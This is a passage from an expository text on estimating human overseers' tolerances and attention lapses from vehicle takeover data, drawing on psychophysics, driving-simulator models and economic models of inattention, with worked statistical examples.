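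A lapse rate estimated from a few test cases is also imprecise. Most participants in *Psychophysics with children* made no errors in 16 easy trials, and a single error corresponded to a lapse rate of 12.5%, twice the error rate, because someone who guesses between two answers is right half the time. An overseer who misses one of 16 glaring faults has an estimated lapse rate of about 6%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from below 1% to 30%. If the rate is fixed at zero, isolated lapses can bias the estimated threshold, so *Enhancing simulations with intra-subject variability* lets the rate vary between 0 and 10%.

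The rat experiment in *Time-adaptive modulation of evidence evaluation in rat posterior parietal cortex* shows how to combine several of these remedies in one session. The rats listened to a stream of clicks that could speed up at a random moment by a varying amount. They had 0.8 seconds to respond to a change, and in some trials the clicks never sped up. The researchers knew when each change began and how large it was, so they could count hits, misses and false alarms. An engineer could give overseers a similar session with drifting cars before relying on their ordinary logs.

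### Joint models of driving

Mole and colleagues' analysis comes closest to the drift example. They modelled the time left before the car would leave the road, with a separate average and spread for each driver. They treated trials that ended without a takeover as censored observations. They excluded takeovers before the fault, but their model has no term for needless takeovers after it. A few of those may have been counted as very fast reactions.

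The model also estimated that drivers who had to listen for target letters while they watched the road took over with about 0.1 seconds less to spare, and that their timing varied about 10% more. An engineer who did not know about the letters might have mistaken the later takeovers for slightly greater tolerance. The model does not estimate anyone's tolerance, because every driver had the same instruction to keep the car on the road.

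Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Bounded-Rationality Modeling of Early-Stage Takeover in Shared-Control Driving*, estimate something closer to a preference together with a driver's limitations. Their model describes how people drive just after a takeover, using the following quantities:

- how noisy the driver's perception of distance is, with one value for nearby vehicles and a cap for distant ones
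- how strongly the driver dislikes closing in on the vehicle ahead
- how long the driver's actions take to reach the car

The model simulates half a second of driving under many combinations of these values and gives more weight to those that match what the driver did. It then updates them as the driver continues. The data came from 41 people, who each completed 32 takeovers in a simulator.

The model predicted 89.5% of 200 collisions at least half a second in advance, while a version without the human limitations predicted 41.5%. Every episode in this test ended in a collision, so the test could not measure the model's false-alarm rate.

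Sun and colleagues also compared the estimates with eye-tracking records, a more direct test of whether the values mean what their names suggest. When the estimated noise was unusually high, the driver's gaze was usually abnormal too, with an average match rate above 75%. About half of the periods of abnormal gaze had no counterpart in the estimates. Many matches would occur by chance, because the rules classify at least 35% of moments as abnormal before smoothing, and any overlap counts as a match.

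### When two models fit equally well

Laboratory studies of continuous watching have richer data than takeover logs, but the data are still ambiguous. In *Balancing true and false detection of intermittent sensory targets*, Geuzebroek, Craddock and colleagues (2023) asked 14 people to watch a cloud of randomly moving dots and respond when some of the dots moved upwards together for one second. Each block had only strong targets, only weak targets, or a mix of both. People made almost no false alarms when they expected strong targets. When they expected weak ones, they made a false alarm in about 9% of two-second gaps between targets.

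Two models fitted the hits, false alarms and reaction times well, and neither fitted better than the other. The more obvious one assumes that people demanded more total evidence when the targets were strong. The other assumes that people ignored weak evidence and added up only the rest. Electrical recordings from the scalp agreed much better with the second model. They suggested that people needed less of a build-up before responding to strong targets, which contradicts the first.

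Behaviour alone could not have distinguished between these explanations. The difference matters to an engineer if the machine's faults change, because an overseer who ignores weak evidence may never respond to a slow drift, while one who adds up all the evidence will eventually respond.

*Quantifying decision-making in dynamic, continuously evolving environments* (Ruesseler, Weber and colleagues, 2023) shows how a measurement can appear to measure one quantity while depending mainly on another. Its 24 participants also watched moving dots, but the researchers added random fluctuations to the motion and recorded them. Averaging the fluctuations that preceded false alarms shows what prompted people to respond. When real targets were rare, the fluctuations that prompted these responses extended further back in time.

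In simulations, a higher threshold for responding produced the pattern seen when targets were rare, and the rate of forgetting had little effect on it, so the pattern doesn't show that people forgot old evidence more slowly then. The simulations also showed that someone could forget faster, compensate with a lower threshold and still earn almost as many points. We therefore can't tell from good performance which combination a person uses.

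Engineers could use the same technique by adding small, harmless wobbles to a car's path and recording them. If needless takeovers tend to follow wobbles to the left, the driver is responding to the car's position. If they follow no pattern, boredom or some other unrelated reason is more likely.

### Lessons from people who never switch

Economists study a close counterpart to silence in the many people who keep the same insurance plan every year, either because they like it or because they never look at the alternatives. *What Do Consumers Consider Before They Choose?* (Abaluck and Adams-Prassl, 2021) describes one type of model in which people are either "asleep" and keep their default plan, or awake and compare every plan. The overseer's default is to let the machine continue, and a lapse corresponds to being asleep.

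The method compares how people respond to price changes in their own plan and in other plans. For someone who compares all the plans, a $100 price rise for their own plan has the same effect as a $100 price cut for every other plan. But a customer who isn't comparing plans may start when their own price rises, and won't notice price cuts elsewhere. If people respond more to changes in their own plan, the difference shows how much those changes affect attention.

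The same reasoning gives a simple formula for takeovers. Suppose the chance of a takeover is the chance that the overseer attends multiplied by the chance that an attentive overseer would act, and that only the machine's behaviour affects attention. For small changes of equal value to the overseer,

relative rise in attention = (extra takeovers when the machine gets worse − extra takeovers when taking over gets easier) / takeover rate

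Suppose overseers take over in 10% of episodes, and that worse behaviour and an easier takeover increase the value of taking over by the same amount. If worse behaviour adds 3 percentage points to the takeover rate and an easier takeover adds 1, then worse behaviour raised attention by about 20% of its earlier level. Estimating the level itself requires more information, such as how overseers respond to a fault so glaring that everyone notices it. The main difficulty is making the two changes equal in value. Insurance premiums are already in dollars, but an engineer would have to use experimental payments or something similar.

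Abaluck and Adams-Prassl tested their approach in a laboratory, where participants chose from known subsets of ten goods. Using only the choices, their model accurately estimated how often each good had been available and what people preferred. They then applied it to prescription drug insurance for older Americans, a market in which over 90% of people keep their plan. They found much inattention but also real costs of getting used to a new plan, so inaction was partly inattention and partly preference. Moving everyone to a cheaper plan by default would bring negligible benefits on average, while moving only those who would save at least $300 would bring large ones. A policy based on either explanation alone would have been worse.

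An overseer who cares more about a task will probably watch it more closely, so the lapse rate and the tolerance may rise and fall together. Barseghyan, Molinari and Thirkettle (2019), in *Discrete Choice under Risk with Limited Consideration*, allow for such a link between attention and preference in a study of how households choose the deductible (the part of a loss they pay themselves) on car and home insurance. They estimate that households indifferent to risk consider each of the safer options 15% less often than extremely cautious households do.

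To separate the two influences, Barseghyan and colleagues need a variable that changes the value of the options but is unrelated to people's preferences. In their data, this variable is the price. In a takeover experiment, it could be the drift speed, if the engineer assigns it at random. Speed in ordinary driving would not work, because cautious people may choose slower roads.

### Too many unknowns for too few takeovers

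A single overseer's log usually contains too few takeovers to support a model with six or seven unknowns. With 20 takeovers, such a model may fit noise in the data, and its estimates may be worse than those of a crude rule. Engineers have several ways to address this problem.

They can pool data across overseers with a *hierarchical model*, which estimates the whole group and each member together. It moves each person's estimate towards the group average, by more when there is less data about that person. Suppose tolerances in a group average 60 cm with a standard deviation of 15 cm, and one overseer's own takeovers suggest 90 cm:

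| Takeovers by this overseer | Standard error of their own estimate | Hierarchical estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 20 cm | 71 cm |
| 40 | 6 cm | 85 cm |

The model weights each overseer's own estimate by the variance between people divided by the sum of that variance and the estimate's squared standard error. Pooling reduces random error, but it makes an unusual overseer with little data look more ordinary than they are. It also can't remove a bias that everyone shares, such as one caused by a poor camera angle.

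How much data an engineer needs from each person depends on what the engineer measures, because a person's habits can be stable even when their single responses are erratic. In Mole and colleagues' experiment, single responses varied more within a person than between people. Ruesseler and colleagues averaged over about two hours of watching per person and found that people differed from one another more than the same person differed between conditions.

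When the data can't fix a value, engineers can report a range. For example, they may know only that the delay was between 0.5 and 2.5 seconds. If the overseer took over when the car was 80 cm from the centre and drifting away at 20 cm per second, the tolerance was between 30 and 70 cm. That may be enough for a design decision, because keeping the car within 30 cm of the centre is acceptable anywhere in that range, while a drift to 80 cm exceeds even the highest value.

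Researchers can also test the model on data not used to fit it. Wang and Zhou tested theirs on drivers left out of the fitting, which guards against a model that captures only the habits of particular people. Predicting takeovers in a new condition is a harder test. For example, a model fitted to drifts of 20 and 30 cm per second should also predict takeovers at 40 cm per second.

The choice of condition matters because a model can predict takeovers well and still be wrong about the preference. The driver described earlier has a tolerance of 60 cm but needs another 24 cm to see that the car has gone too far. A model that gives this driver a tolerance of 84 cm will predict every takeover correctly at any speed. The engineer can expose the mistake only by changing what the driver can see. If a new display reduced the extra distance from 24 cm to 4 cm, the driver would take over 20 cm sooner,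 but the model would predict no change.
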